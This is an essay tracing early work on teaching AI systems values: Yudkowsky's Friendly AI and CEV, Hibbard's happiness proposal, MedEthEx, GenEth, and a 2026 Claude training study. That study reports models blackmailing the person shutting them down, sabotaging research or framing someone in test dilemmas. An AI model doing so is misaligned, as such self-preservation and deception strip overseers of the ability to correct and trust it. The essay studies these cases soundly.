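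When a programmer is confident that something is wrong but cannot fully explain why, they can mark the judgment as an anchor to signal to the AI that there are probably further reasons to find. The AI can look for them by asking more questions or by using what it knows about people. If the AI refutes the programmer's stated argument, it keeps the anchored judgment for the time being and looks for a better argument, so that a sound judgment is not lost because it was poorly defended.

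Anchors would partly answer Hooker and Kim's complaint that the Andersons recorded ethicists' verdicts without good reasons for them. The AI could still start with an unexplained intuition, but it would treat the missing explanation as something to investigate.

### Treating the source code as evidence

Causal validity semantics extend the same approach to the AI's whole design. The AI regards everything about itself, including its code, as the result of what its programmers were trying to do. Yudkowsky compared this to typing the word "friendly". If it comes out as "frqendly", the typist corrects the typo unless there is a reason to think the new word is better. A faulty line of code is like the typo, because it makes the result differ from what the programmers intended.

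The code therefore has no special authority. A programmer who wrote a craving for ice cream into it would achieve no more than one who typed, "I think you should have a craving for ice cream." Either way, the AI learns only that a programmer thought the craving was a good idea.

Training for this would begin with a simple typing error. The programmer would type "You have been Fierndly" and then correct the spelling, to teach the AI that a person's words can differ from what the person meant. Later lessons would involve mistakes in the programmer's thinking, starting with simple factual errors.

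This would allow the AI to revise how it learned as well as what it had learned. If the programmers concluded that even causal validity semantics were a mistake, the AI should be able to agree and rewrite itself as they ought to have written it. It would judge each part of its design by the standards of the whole, a process Yudkowsky called renormalization. This resembles Rawls's reflective equilibrium, except that the AI could also revise its own code.

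He wanted the process to end in a morality based on characteristics that nearly all humans share, rather than on the programmers' personal beliefs. He thought that if everyone's motives were added together, selfish ones would largely cancel out, because each person favours someone different, while altruistic ones would reinforce one another. But a widespread prejudice against a small group would not cancel out. To remove it, the AI would need to learn principles such as moral symmetry and apply them against what most people felt.

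Yudkowsky also found a philosophical problem with the common assumption that a result cannot be more valid than its cause. An AI that accepted this assumption and traced its goals back through its programmers and evolution would eventually reach a universe with no valid goals, and would have to conclude that its own were not valid either. He argued that the assumption defeats itself, because it would also remove any reason to accept it. He admitted he was "slightly shaky" on the details.

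### Why the teaching starts early

An AI that learns to protect its goals before it learns that they might be wrong may refuse further lessons. Yudkowsky therefore wanted each kind of semantics in place before the AI could make the mistake that kind was meant to prevent.

| Semantics | What the AI can learn to do | When it becomes necessary |
|---|---|---|
| External reference | Accept corrections to its goal and ask about it | When the AI could resist changes to its goals |
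| Shaper/anchor | Find the reasons for a judgment and apply them elsewhere | When its decisions depend on where the programmers' knowledge comes from |
| Causal validity | Question its own design | When it could understand that design, or decide that its makers were fundamentally wrong |

Yudkowsky hoped that the programmers and the young AI would agree about safeguards, so that the programmers would not have to control it by force. He called this unity of will, and it depended on both thinking of the AI in the third person. A young AI assessing another new and untested AI would probably recommend precautions. Without any bias in its own favour, it should recommend the same precautions for itself.

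The AI should never hide its thoughts from the programmers. To understand why, it needs to know how they correct it. They observe what it is thinking, compare its idea of Friendliness with their own better one, and change the AI to bring its idea closer to theirs. An AI that wants to be Friendly would defeat its own purpose by interfering with this process. Yudkowsky hoped the AI would understand this well enough to restore the rule against hiding its thoughts if someone removed it.

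In *Re*, a reply to a reader on the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky (2002) gave an example of such teaching that he thought he should have put in the book. A programmer tells an AI called Aileen that, while it is young, it should usually defer if its programmers are horrified by what it plans to do. When Aileen asks why, the programmer explains that a young AI is more likely than its programmers to be mistaken, and that it can probably repair the damage later if it wrongly obeys them, but perhaps not if it wrongly refuses.

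Aileen objects that it cannot give this rule enough weight without distorting the rest of its reasoning. The programmer points out that all its reasoning depends on the programmers' intentions, and that if it can see a real mistake now, it will probably still see it after cooperating for a while. Aileen accepts this and works out for itself one situation in which it should become more suspicious of the programmers. It should also keep deferring a little longer than seems necessary, then stop when it is "grown up enough". Yudkowsky added that a team having such a conversation with a real AI would be in serious trouble, because an AI that intelligent should have learned all this long before.

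Yudkowsky recognized in the book that starting early poses a difficulty. Moral philosophy is one of the most sophisticated subjects there is, so a young AI's guesses about it might be useless, and might still be useless when the AI first became able to improve itself very quickly. He suggested letting the AI practise with very low confidence in its guesses, so that it could learn from being wrong. The programmers would also give it an outline of the important ideas to fill in as it became more intelligent.

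The mature AI would then take over most of the work. It would hold what Yudkowsky called a wisdom tournament, in which it imagined facing an old philosophical problem without the knowledge that had solved it, and looked for general methods that would have worked anyway. He hoped that such an AI could eventually deal with any moral problem a human could, but called this conclusion "very tentative".

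### An untested design

Nobody built the AI that *Creating Friendly AI* describes. In 2001 Yudkowsky was still looking forward to the Singularity Institute starting to code its own AI, and in the 2002 post he still wrote about building it as a future task. The probabilities in his examples are therefore calculated from assumed numbers.

Most of the design needed an AI that could understand English, model its programmers' minds and reason about its own code, and no such AI existed. External reference semantics were an exception. Yudkowsky thought they were fairly simple and that a programmer could add them to any existing system with explicitly stated goals. A small experiment might have shown whether a program uncertain about its goal would accept corrections and ask useful questions.

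Without such tests, Yudkowsky had to judge the design by trying to imagine how it could fail. In 2002 he felt "tentatively ready" to say that the AI would be able to recognize as wrong anything he could imagine going wrong.

### The change in 2004

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) revised the theory's account of what a Friendly AI should try to do. The AI would now work out what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were". It would give most weight to wishes on which people strongly agreed.

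In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred must choose between two boxes and wants the one that contains a diamond. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. In Yudkowsky's terms, Fred's decision is to take box A, but his volition is to take box B, because he would choose that box if he knew where the diamond was. The AI would try to make the same kind of correction for people's moral views, including those they might abandon after years of thought.

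This changed what the programmers had to teach. In the earlier design, their own ethics served as a first approximation while the AI was too young to find anything better. In the new design, the AI would look for moral answers in the minds of everyone alive, using a procedure the programmers chose. Yudkowsky wrote that the programmers did not deserve a larger vote than anyone else. They would still have to train the AI to carry out the procedure, but he expected this to involve technical exercises, such as games in which teams of agents push billiard balls. The young AI would also call a programmer if people's extrapolated wishes were too chaotic to interpret.

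Yudkowsky wrote that once the AI was extrapolating humanity's wishes, the programmers could stop it but must not adjust the results to suit themselves. They might also appoint what he called a Last Judge, who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

The break with the earlier theory was smaller than it may seem, because the 2001 book already aimed at a morality that did not depend on who the programmers were. The programmers also kept some influence. They did not need to get the first procedure exactly right, since humanity's extrapolated wishes could replace it with a better one, but Yudkowsky accepted that different starting procedures might lead to different final ones, each acceptable by its own standards.

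"Coherent Extrapolated Volition" describes what Yudkowsky wanted but not how to achieve it, so it contains nothing like the lessons about traffic or surnames in Creating Friendly AI. Such lessons would also be harder to give. A programmer could correct the traffic AI about a vehicle's speed because the programmer knew the right answer. A programmer could also open the boxes to see which one holds Fred's diamond, but would have no way to check what Fred would believe after fifty more years of moral growth.

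## What each design does with a misleading example or a mistaken teacher

Teaching by example can fail in two ways. A learner can infer the wrong rule from correct answers, because more than one rule fits them. The teacher can also give a wrong answer, and the result then depends largely on whether the learner can notice the mistake.

### The story of the tank classifier

Yudkowsky liked to illustrate misleading examples with a story about the US Army. Researchers want a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks. They take 100 photographs of tanks among trees and 100 of trees alone, train the network on half of each set, and find that it classifies the other half perfectly. When the Pentagon tries it on new photographs, it does no better than chance. The researchers photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny ones, so the network learned to recognize the weather.

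Every label in this story is correct. Keeping half of the photographs back for testing is normally good practice, but it could not reveal the problem because the weather matched the labels in those photographs too. The 14 cases used to test MedEthEx were similarly limited because they all came from the dilemma the program had learned from, and the contradictions in its rule appear only outside that dilemma.

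The story is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend*, an investigation of its origins, collects versions from the early 1990s onwards that differ in almost every detail, including whose tanks they were and whether the clue was cloud, shadow angles or how the film was developed. Yudkowsky himself wrote that he had never found an original source. The most likely origin is a talk in the early 1960s about a network that recognized tanks. The computer scientist Edward Fredkin remembered suggesting afterwards that it had only learned to tell bright pictures from dim ones. Nobody seems to have confirmed this. Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall, who did similar research at Philco-Ford, processed their photographs in a way that should have removed differences in overall brightness, and the Army thought well enough of the project to classify its final reports.

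Real classifiers make this kind of mistake, though usually a milder one. The same investigation mentions a program that identified horses by a copyright watermark. It also describes a program that learned to recognize cars from one collection of images. In a test, the program was 57% accurate on that collection and 36% accurate on another, so it had learned something about cars as well as something about the collection.

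### Teaching a machine to value happiness

Bill Hibbard, a computer scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, proposed in 2001 that intelligent machines should have love for all humans as their basic emotion. Simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers would then hard-wire the result into much more intelligent machines, so that people's happiness reinforced what the machines had been doing and people's unhappiness discouraged it. Hibbard preferred this to rules such as Asimov's laws, which he thought were hopelessly ambiguous.

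In a 2003 mailing-list argument, Yudkowsky objected that a drug that kept everyone euphoric would satisfy this goal, and so would quintillions of tiny mechanical mannequins. The machine would seem to work well until it had the power to replace people. In a 2006 draft chapter for a book on global catastrophic risks, he discussed Hibbard's proposal alongside the tank story and asked whether such a superintelligence would leave the galaxy "tiled with tiny molecular pictures of smiley-faces".

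Hibbard objected that he had never proposed using a network like the army's. He wrote that a superintelligent machine would recognize human expressions better than people do, and that a smiley would not fool it. In *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard (2006) accused Yudkowsky of contradicting himself by imagining a machine that could control the galaxy but could not tell a smiley from a human face.

Yudkowsky answered that telling two things apart is easy, but deciding which category each belongs to is difficult. Suppose the training examples are three human smiles, which the teacher marks as good, and a number of dogs, cats, boats and cars, marked as bad. These examples fit both the rule that only human smiles are good and the rule that anything smile-shaped is good. The machine can distinguish a molecular smiley from a person, but the examples don't determine whether the smiley is good.

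Any program can tell photographs of tanks from photographs of forests, because the pixels differ. If the army had wanted a weather detector, it could have trained one on the same 200 photographs with the same labels, and a network that learned to find tanks would have seemed to be the one in error. Yudkowsky concluded that more computing power would not fix the problem, since a network the size of a planet could make the same mistake with the same examples.

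Hibbard replied that people agree almost unanimously about what a human is, and that a machine rewarded for agreeing with them would learn to classify things as they do. He had already revised his design this way in 2004. One learning process would keep updating the machine's idea of people and their happiness, and would be rewarded when people agreed with it. A second process would use happiness as its reward to learn how to act.

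Hibbard told Yudkowsky that he now rejected the hard-wired version and asked him to criticize a stronger one. In that version, the machine recognizes emotions as accurately as any person and keeps relearning how as people change. It counts the dead as maximally unhappy, so it gains nothing by killing unhappy people. It averages happiness, so it gains nothing simply by changing the number of people. It also gives unhappiness extra weight and works out what makes each person happy in the long term.

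Yudkowsky thought the 2004 revision had the same fault. A machine that seeks agreement might count tiny speakers chirping "Yes! Good job!" as people agreeing with it. Continued learning would not necessarily correct this. A young machine cannot make molecular smileys or speakers, so nobody gets the chance to teach it that they don't count. Yudkowsky pointed out that once it can make them, people's frowns will be a tiny fraction of the reinforcement it receives. The revised design is also circular, because it counts the agreement of whatever the machine currently recognizes as people. If the machine wrongly included something else, that thing's "agreement" could confirm the error.

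Hibbard was right that a very intelligent machine could learn what people mean by happiness. But a machine can know how people classify something without using that classification in its goals, and his original design fixed the goals before the machine was intelligent. The revision improves on the original design if the machine still correctly identifies its teachers when it becomes powerful.

Better recognition is no help with the euphoria drug, since people who have taken it really are smiling. Hibbard eventually accepted a version of this objection. Hibbard (2014), in *Ethical Artificial Intelligence*, wrote that his 2001 proposal might cause AI systems to alter humans so that they expressed more happiness. His solution was to change who does the judging. Let *u*(person, future) be the value, from 0 to 1, that a person places on a possible future. An AI that tries to maximize the average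 of

*u*(person as they will be in that future, that future)

can succeed by changing the people. Hibbard's corrected AI would maximize the average of

*u*(person as they are now, that future).

Suppose Ann rates an ordinary good future at 0.7, both now and when it arrives. In another future, the AI has operated on her brain and she rates her life at 1, but she would rate that future at 0.05 if she could see it now. The AI should operate on her brain under the first formula but not under the second.

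The AI would get these ratings by querying detailed models of people, which an earlier program would have learned by watching them without acting. This addresses the missing smiley fairly well, because the AI can show its model of Ann a galaxy full of smileys and ask what she thinks of it, even if no teacher thought of including one in a lesson. But the models then have to predict correctly how people would react to things nobody has ever seen, and they are also based on examples.

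Using today's people as judges has another drawback. In 2003 Yudkowsky told Hibbard that a Friendly AI needed the human capacity for moral growth, "not a morality frozen in time", because future people would almost certainly see the present generation as barbarians. Hibbard's equations allow for judges from a later date, but the AI might then gain by influencing people before that date, unless something else in the design prevented it.

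### Examples with reasons and examples without

Yudkowsky and Hibbard argued about machines that neither of them could build. Researchers can now run experiments on a similar problem in language models, which learn partly from examples of good conduct and sometimes generalize too narrowly from them.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied Claude, Anthropic's language model. Earlier versions had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas. In one of these, Claude can blackmail the man in charge of shutting it down, because it has read e-mails revealing that he is having an affair. The team trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples, then measured how often each copy misbehaved in three tests, which gave it the chance to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The table gives average rates. A token is a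 word or part of a word.

| Training examples | Amount of text | Misbehaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Dilemmas like those in the tests, in which the AI behaves well | About 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that say more about ethics and values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| A larger set with the fuller answers | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
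| Advice to people who face ethical dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | 1% or less |

To get the fuller answers, the researchers gave the model extra instructions, such as to be open about its uncertainty and to oppose deception. They removed these instructions before training, so the copies learned only from the answers.

Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in separate automated audits, which covered a much wider range of situations. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on such dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the test. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on them. The copy trained on examples of giving advice had the best overall score in the audit. Its examples were quite unlike the tests, because the person asking for help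 faced the dilemma and Claude had nothing to gain or lose.

This makes the tank story useful even if nobody ever built the classifier. A developer who looked only at the blackmail test would have thought the problem was solved.

Anthropic has written a constitution for Claude, which describes how it should behave and why. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs, rather than on questions and answers, also cut the blackmail rate, from 65% to 19%. The benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of such background more directly. They trained two models on different documents about their intended values, then gave both the same examples of good behaviour. The models ended up with different values, so the examples alone had not determined what they learned.

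Some of Claude's improvement may have come from better judgments rather than better explanations of them. To make the advice, Claude wrote a first answer and then rewrote it to fit the relevant part of the constitution. When the team left out the rewriting, the misbehaviour rate was 19%, not much better than with no training, so the advice format did little by itself. Kutasov and colleagues also acknowledged that they did not fully understand why several of their methods worked.

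They also found that, after training on the constitution, models gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think. Such a model has learned what its teachers want without entirely adopting it. Yudkowsky worried about this possibility in his argument with Hibbard.

Yudkowsky wanted an AI to look for the reasons behind its programmers' judgments so that it could apply those reasons elsewhere. The experiments offer some support for that idea, but Claude had read an enormous amount of human moral argument before these lessons, and a young seed AI would not have had that advantage.

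The researchers tried using the model that normally scored Claude's answers to choose training examples. This worked even worse than simply choosing answers in which the AI had behaved well. They believed the scoring model was bad at assessing how an AI should behave in such dilemmas.

### One wrong answer in MedEthEx and GenEth

Suppose a patient fully understands her illness and refuses a treatment that would prevent some harm and improve her life somewhat. By the standards of the ethicists behind MedEthEx, the doctor should accept her refusal. But the teacher enters "try again" as the right answer, either by accident or out of a sincere belief that doctors should press such patients. None of the early teams reported testing such a case, but their designs determine much of what would happen.

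In MedEthEx, the differentials for trying again are 2 on nonmaleficence, 2 on beneficence and −3 on autonomy. If the training set also includes the man who refuses an antibiotic for religious reasons, no rule can fit both cases. He has more to lose than she does, yet accepting his refusal is right and accepting hers is marked wrong. Each clause sets only minimum differentials, so any clause that favours accepting his refusal also favours accepting hers. The team would know something was wrong, but the program could not identify which answer to change.

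If the woman's case replaces his in the training set, a consistent rule exists. With the program's usual preference for loose clauses, an action is preferable if it meets any of these conditions:

- its differential for nonmaleficence is at least 1
- its differential for beneficence is at least 3
- its differentials are at least −1 for nonmaleficence, −3 for beneficence and −1 for autonomy.

Two of the three clauses ignore autonomy, so patients who understand their situation get the same answers as patients who believe a false rumour. A single label therefore makes the answers wrong in 7 of the 18 possible cases.

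Nothing inside the program would reveal this. If the teacher had made a slip, a test on the 14 other cases would expose it, because six of the program's answers would differ from the teacher's. If the teacher really believed that doctors should press such patients, the teacher's own answers to the test cases would probably contain the same error, and the program would get full marks. To find the error, the team would then need a second ethicist who disagreed with the teacher.

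GenEth has a better chance of detecting the mistake. Suppose its ethicist had earlier judged a different patient with the same scores and had correctly accepted the refusal. GenEth would detect the contradiction and look for a missing feature or a finer scale. An ethicist who had made a slip would probably see it then, but one who believed the wrong answer might look for a difference between the patients and find one, perhaps that the woman has small children. GenEth would then add a duty to protect dependants, and the mistake could affect its advice about every parent who refuses treatment. Without the earlier patient, there would be no contradiction, and the mistake could go undetected in GenEth as it could in MedEthEx.

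People are good at finding reasons for judgments they never made. Hibbard describes experiments in which men looked at photographs of two women and said which face they preferred. The researchers sometimes secretly handed them the other photograph, and many of the men happily explained why they had chosen it. A program that asks its teacher for reasons can therefore get a sincere answer that has little to do with the original judgment.

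### Outvoting the teacher in Guarini's network

Guarini's network has no phrases for refusing treatment. A comparable mistake would be to label "Jack allows Jill to die out of revenge" as permissible. The network need not fit every example exactly, so correct examples can outvote a wrong one. Suppose ten training cases involve revenge, nine of them with the correct label of −1 and one with the wrong label of 1, and the network cannot tell them apart. If training minimizes the squared error, its output for all ten will settle at the average label:

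(9 × −1 + 1) / 10 = −0.8.

With zero as the dividing line, the network would still classify all ten as impermissible. MedEthEx could not ignore its bad example in this way, because its rule had to cover every positive case.

In practice the network can often distinguish the cases by their other phrases. With enough training it might memorize the bad example as an exception and become more lenient about similar cases. Guarini's analysis of the hidden units could help detect a mislabelled case, since such a case might lie among cases with the opposite verdict. But the case in which Jill kills Jack to escape an imposed burden also lay closer to the opposite group, and Guarini had labelled it as he intended. A case's odd position can therefore indicate either a mistake or a real exception.

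A contrast case would be clearer evidence. If Jack may let Jill die out of revenge but Jill may not let Jack die for the same reason, the cases differ only in who does it to whom, and few people would defend judging them differently. The network would not make this comparison by itself, so a person would have to spot the inconsistency, change the label and retrain the network.

### How a seed AI might catch its programmer's mistake

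Only the seed AI was meant to be able to conclude that its teacher was wrong. It would treat the programmer's answer about the woman who refuses treatment as evidence of what is right. For example, it might expect programmers to say "try again" 95% of the time when that is the right answer and 1% of the time when it is not.

| AI's initial confidence that the doctor should accept | Probability that "try again" is right, before the programmer speaks | Probability afterwards |
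|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 91% |
| 99.9% | 0.1% | 9% |

The less experienced AI adopts the mistake, while the more confident one, which has perhaps learned why informed refusals matter, suspects an error and can ask the programmer whether he meant what he typed.

The AI thus relies on its earlier lessons to catch the mistake, but those lessons came from the same programmers, as did its first estimate of how often they are wrong. It will notice a bad answer that conflicts with a hundred good lessons, but it will miss a prejudice that runs through all of its lessons.

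Hibbard criticized this part of the theory in 2003, complaining that Yudkowsky's guidelines used words such as "valid", "good" and "mistaken" without defining them rigorously, and left their meaning to the programmers or the AI. A wealthy company or a government could define them to serve its own interests, so Hibbard wanted public regulation of AI values.

Yudkowsky agreed that the theory was incomplete. He wrote that a finished theory would have to specify how to teach the AI and use only things in the physical world, the AI's sensory information, and computations the AI could perform. But he did not believe that government officials could tell whether a design was safe by looking at it. He worried less about selfish teachers than about people who got the definitions wrong by accident.

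Yudkowsky's main protection against such accidents was redundancy. In the 2002 message that contained the imaginary lesson with Aileen, he wanted the AI to have many overlapping ways of reaching a moral conclusion, so that it could use the others to recognize an error in one. Programmers could also stress-test a copy of the AI on secure hardware until it failed, then teach the AI what it would have needed to know to avoid that failure.

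The lesson includes a way to recognize bad teachers. The programmer asks Aileen to imagine people who are horrified by what their AI plans to do. If they would still object after becoming more intelligent, the AI is probably mistaken. Others might be horrified only because the AI has turned out altruistic and they will not get to rule the world. They would change their minds if they were wiser, so the AI may be right to continue. Aileen infers that programmers are also more likely to be wrong if they start contradicting what they taught earlier about recognizing mistakes to win the AI's agreement.

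But when Aileen first hears about the horrified programmers, it asks what to do if greater intelligence made every human selfish. By the programmer's own test, the selfish view should win. The programmer wants Aileen to go on valuing everyone, including people not yet born, though he is very unsure of this and asks Aileen to check any conclusions with a programmer. He may well be right, but Aileen can judge his answer only by what he and his colleagues have already taught it.

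### The cost of letting the learner disagree

An AI that can overrule a mistaken programmer can also overrule one who is right. Yudkowsky wanted a young AI usually to defer, because wrongly refusing would be harder to undo than wrongly obeying. Suppose that wrongly refusing is a hundred times as costly, and let *p* be the probability that the programmers are wrong. The AI should refuse only if

*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 100,

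which means that *p* must be greater than 100/101, or about 99%. This rule sounds cautious, but an AI with a distorted idea of morality could easily be 99% sure of itself. It would also have learned the relative costs from its programmers.

In 2003 Yudkowsky was even more cautious, writing that a young Friendly AI should not act in the real world at all. If it had to, he would trust a programmer's judgment over the AI's, though he might give the AI a veto. This protects people from an immature AI but postpones the question of when the AI has become a better judge than its teachers.

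MedEthEx needs no such arrangement because a doctor can ignore its advice. Its mistake about seven kinds of patient would last until someone corrected the label. A similar mistake in a superintelligent AI might be permanent, so it is far more important for such an AI to recognize its teachers' errors. People would also find it much harder to check whether the AI had identified those errors correctly.

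In the 2006 exchange, Yudkowsky told Hibbard that he no longer held the ideas in *Creating Friendly AI*. He could not think of a positive proposal in it that he would still call correct, except perhaps a standard value-of-information calculation. He still stood by some of its criticisms of other methods.

| Learner | Teacher | Form of example | What it learns | How mistakes get corrected | Power of the learner |
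|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedEthEx | Ethicist | Case with duty scores and the right action | Clauses with minimum differentials | A person changes the label and runs the program again | Gives advice |
| GenEth | Ethicist | Case with features the ethicist names | Duties and clauses | The program detects contradictions and the ethicist resolves them | Produces principles that other machines can act on |
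| Guarini's network | Philosopher | Short description with a verdict | Connection weights | Correct cases may outvote the error, or a person relabels and retrains | Classifies cases |
| Hibbard's 2004 design | People in general | Expressions of agreement and happiness | What happiness is and how to promote it | The machine keeps learning from people's reactions | Could be superintelligent |
| Claude | Anthropic's researchers, with Claude writing many of the examples | Answers with reasons, documents and stories | Connection weights that shape its conduct | Researchers run tests and audits, then change the training | Converses and uses software tools |
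| Seed AI | Programmers | Judgments with reasons | A revisable hypothesis about what is good | The AI asks questions and revises its goals and code | Could become superintelligent |

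## How far the two communities read each other

Early machine ethicists and the writers at the Singularity Institute faced many of the same problems in the same decade, but people on both sides later described them as separate groups, and the published record mostly supports this. At least one leading machine ethicist knew of Yudkowsky's work by 2006, but the field's main authors seldom discussed it. Writers at the Institute began to study machine ethics closely around 2009, mainly to explain why its methods would be unsafe in a very powerful AI.

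### The 2005 symposium and the 2006 special issue

The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI) held the first symposium on machine ethics in Arlington, Virginia, in November 2005, with the Andersons and Armen as chairs. AAAI (2005) lists 19 papers in the proceedings. None of their titles mentions Friendly AI, superintelligence or the Singularity, the predicted moment when AI overtakes human intelligence. The closest is "Ethical Robots: The Future Can Heed Us", a reply to the computer scientist Bill Joy, who had urged people to give up some dangerous technologies in his 2000 essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us".

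Titles don't show what the authors had read, but one rejection is evidence of what the organizers would accept. Bill Hibbard, who had argued with Yudkowsky about teaching machines to value happiness, submitted a paper. In *The Ethics and Politics of Super-Intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2005) warned that intelligent machines could end the rough equality of intelligence among people, and called for a political movement to regulate the machines' motives. The organizers rejected the paper but invited him to present a poster and a short abstract.

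One reviewer thought too many of Hibbard's claims were false or questionable, including his statement that intelligence is the ultimate source of power in the world. The reviewer also doubted that politics should decide the values of machines, since few ethicists would settle a moral dispute by a vote. Hibbard answered that ethicists in democracies know that politics does settle moral questions when the stakes are high.

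In his *Rebuttal to Reviews for 2005 AAAI Symposium on Machine Ethics*, Hibbard complained that the meeting had no serious discussion of what intelligent machines might do to society, such as putting nearly everyone out of work. He added that the organizers had rejected a paper on such questions by "a well-known writer on AI ethics". He did not name the writer, so his remark is not evidence that they rejected a paper by Yudkowsky.

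Hibbard was an aggrieved author, and at least one of his criticisms was wrong. He wrote that every paper about implementation except Guarini's relied on logic, but Rzepka and Araki had proposed counting opinions on the web. The offer of a poster suggests the organizers did not want to exclude his subject altogether.

The Andersons edited the special issue of *IEEE Intelligent Systems* that followed in the summer of 2006, and several people from the symposium wrote for it. In their article, Allen and colleagues wrote "we're not futurists" and said they did not know whether the apparent barriers to AI were real or illusory. But they cited Ray Kurzweil and Hans Moravec, two well-known writers who expected machines to become sentient.

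### What the reference lists contain

Four reference lists give a more direct test. One is from that article, and another is from a 2008 paper by Wallach, Allen and Smit on top-down and bottom-up methods. The other two are from 2007 articles by the Andersons, a report on the symposium and an overview of the field.

| Work | Entries in its reference list | Writers on a future with very advanced machines | Works by Yudkowsky or the Singularity Institute |
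|---|---|---|---|
| Allen and colleagues, 2006 | 12 | Kurzweil, Moravec | 0 |
| The Andersons' symposium report, 2007 | 13 | None | 0 |
| The Andersons' overview, 2007 | 37 | Joy, Dietrich | 0 |
| Wallach, Allen and Smit, 2008 | 24 | None | 0 |

The 86 entries include no reference to Friendly AI's main author or his employer. Only five people wrote the four works, so the sample is too small to show what everyone at the symposium or in the special issue cited. But these five organized much of the field and introduced it to newcomers, who would not have found *Creating Friendly AI* by following the four works' references.

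The Andersons' overview is the most telling of the four because it does discuss the fear of dangerous machines. They mentioned the robot uprising in the play *R.U.R.* and the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and suggested that machine ethics was a more realistic answer to such fears than Joy's proposal. They also considered the worry that a machine might start out ethical and later favour itself, and thought this worry might come from experience with people. The philosopher Eric Dietrich had argued that evolution may have disposed humans to behave unethically, and the Andersons saw a chance to build machines without that disposition.

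Yudkowsky also thought that an AI need not be selfish, but he did not think this was enough to make it safe, because an unselfish AI with a slightly mistaken goal could still do enormous harm. The Andersons' overview does not address that possibility. If they had read *Creating Friendly AI*, they would have found a long discussion of it.

Counting citations in the other direction would be less fair, because Yudkowsky's book appeared four years before the symposium. In the book, Yudkowsky complained that almost all existing discussion was about Asimov's laws or restraining and controlling AIs. This left out a small academic literature. Danielson had published a book on virtuous robots in 1992, James Gips had surveyed ways to build an ethical robot in 1995, and Allen, Varner and Zinser's paper had come out the year before Yudkowsky's book. Yudkowsky may not have known these works, or may have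 thought them too few to contradict his "almost all".

He did want academics to take an interest. He thought their approval of Friendly AI would make any given research project more likely to consider it, though he worried about what would happen if they became fixated on one theory.

### What Wallach and Allen made of Friendly AI

Wallach knew about Yudkowsky's work without citing it. On 10 December 2006 he spoke in Florida at a colloquium on the law of future persons, run by Terasem, a transhumanist organization. He began by distinguishing machine morality from science fiction, saying it was not "about saving the world from the governator and his future minions of robots" (Wallach 2007). Later, after describing Guarini's network, he named Yudkowsky as one of the "key players" who had explicitly addressed how to implement morality in machines.

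For the next few years Wallach treated Friendly AI as another name for his own field. In a December 2008 talk, Wallach (2010) listed it alongside machine ethics, computational ethics and "robo-ethics", and he gave a similar list in a 2009 article for Philosophy Now. This was generous, but it hid a large disagreement, because Yudkowsky was planning for an AI that might become superintelligent within hours.

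According to Wallach's talk, the first section of the last chapter of *Moral Machines*, his 2009 book with Allen, is about the Singularity and the challenge of ensuring that AIs at least as intelligent as people will be friendly to human concerns. The chapter also covers legal responsibility, rights for robots and public policy. It begins with imaginary newspaper headlines, including one about robots marching on Washington for their civil rights. Wallach and Allen wrote that the articles on building moral faculties into machines were "a drop in the proverbial bucket" compared with the large amount of writing on speculative futures. They evidently thought that their own side of the subject was the neglected one.

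Readers who worried about the risks of superhuman AI were dissatisfied with Wallach and Allen's book. A December 2009 review on the blog *Bayesian Investor* called it complacent about those risks and more concerned with software much less intelligent than people.

Allen and Wallach responded to criticism of this kind in a later chapter for the collection *Robot Ethics*. *Allen & Wallach on Friendly AI*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, quotes their reply. They now described "two separate groups", the machine ethics community and the "singularitarians", formed around different expectations of how far AI would advance in the next twenty to fifty years. They saw the value of Yudkowsky's work on goal systems that stay stable as an AI advances, and said a successful design would clearly be useful for artificial moral agents. But they asked whether anyone would produce one, and what other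 technical advances it would need first. They also reported that more projects could now lead to collaboration, which they encouraged.

The post's author was unimpressed by the reply and wrote "Meh." The reply does contain little argument. Yudkowsky could have accepted its point that Friendly AI depends on technology nobody has, and it leaves out the question of whether the problem might need solving before the technology arrives.

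Allen was more dismissive when he wrote for a general audience. In *The Future of Moral Machines*, Allen (2011) called himself skeptical about the Singularity and objected that many believers in it assume intelligence is fundamentally computation. He added that the optimists among them expected superhuman machines to be essentially friendly. That description does not fit Yudkowsky, who had argued for a decade that an AI would be friendly only if its designers knew how to make it so.

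### People who crossed over

J. Storrs Hall, of the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing in California, had connections with both groups. He spoke on "Ethics for Machines" at the same 2006 colloquium as Wallach. In a chapter that the Lifeboat Foundation put online, he describes the Singularity Institute as a reasonably well-funded think tank concerned only with the Singularity. The Andersons included his "Ethics for Machines" in their 2011 collection, *Machine Ethics*. In it, Hall predicted that machines would eventually be able to do anything a human can and might become more intelligent than people. He concluded that people should teach machines their responsibilities in good time.

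The Andersons were willing to publish Hall, who expected superhuman machines. But Hall did not speak for the Singularity Institute, and none of the contributors the Andersons named in their introduction came from it. Hall suggested that intelligent machines might be more moral than people, partly because criminals tend to have lower IQs. Two of the Institute's writers later objected that a machine's intelligence has little to do with IQ, or with the human minds and societies that might explain this pattern.

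Ben Goertzel had discussed Yudkowsky's theory much earlier, in a 2002 essay. He called the theory fairly detailed and set out his own plan for giving an AI values through both programming and experience. This was some years before he and Bugaj described their stages of moral development. But Goertzel was trying to build a general AI himself, so his essay is better evidence of debate among researchers with that goal than of contact with academic machine ethics.

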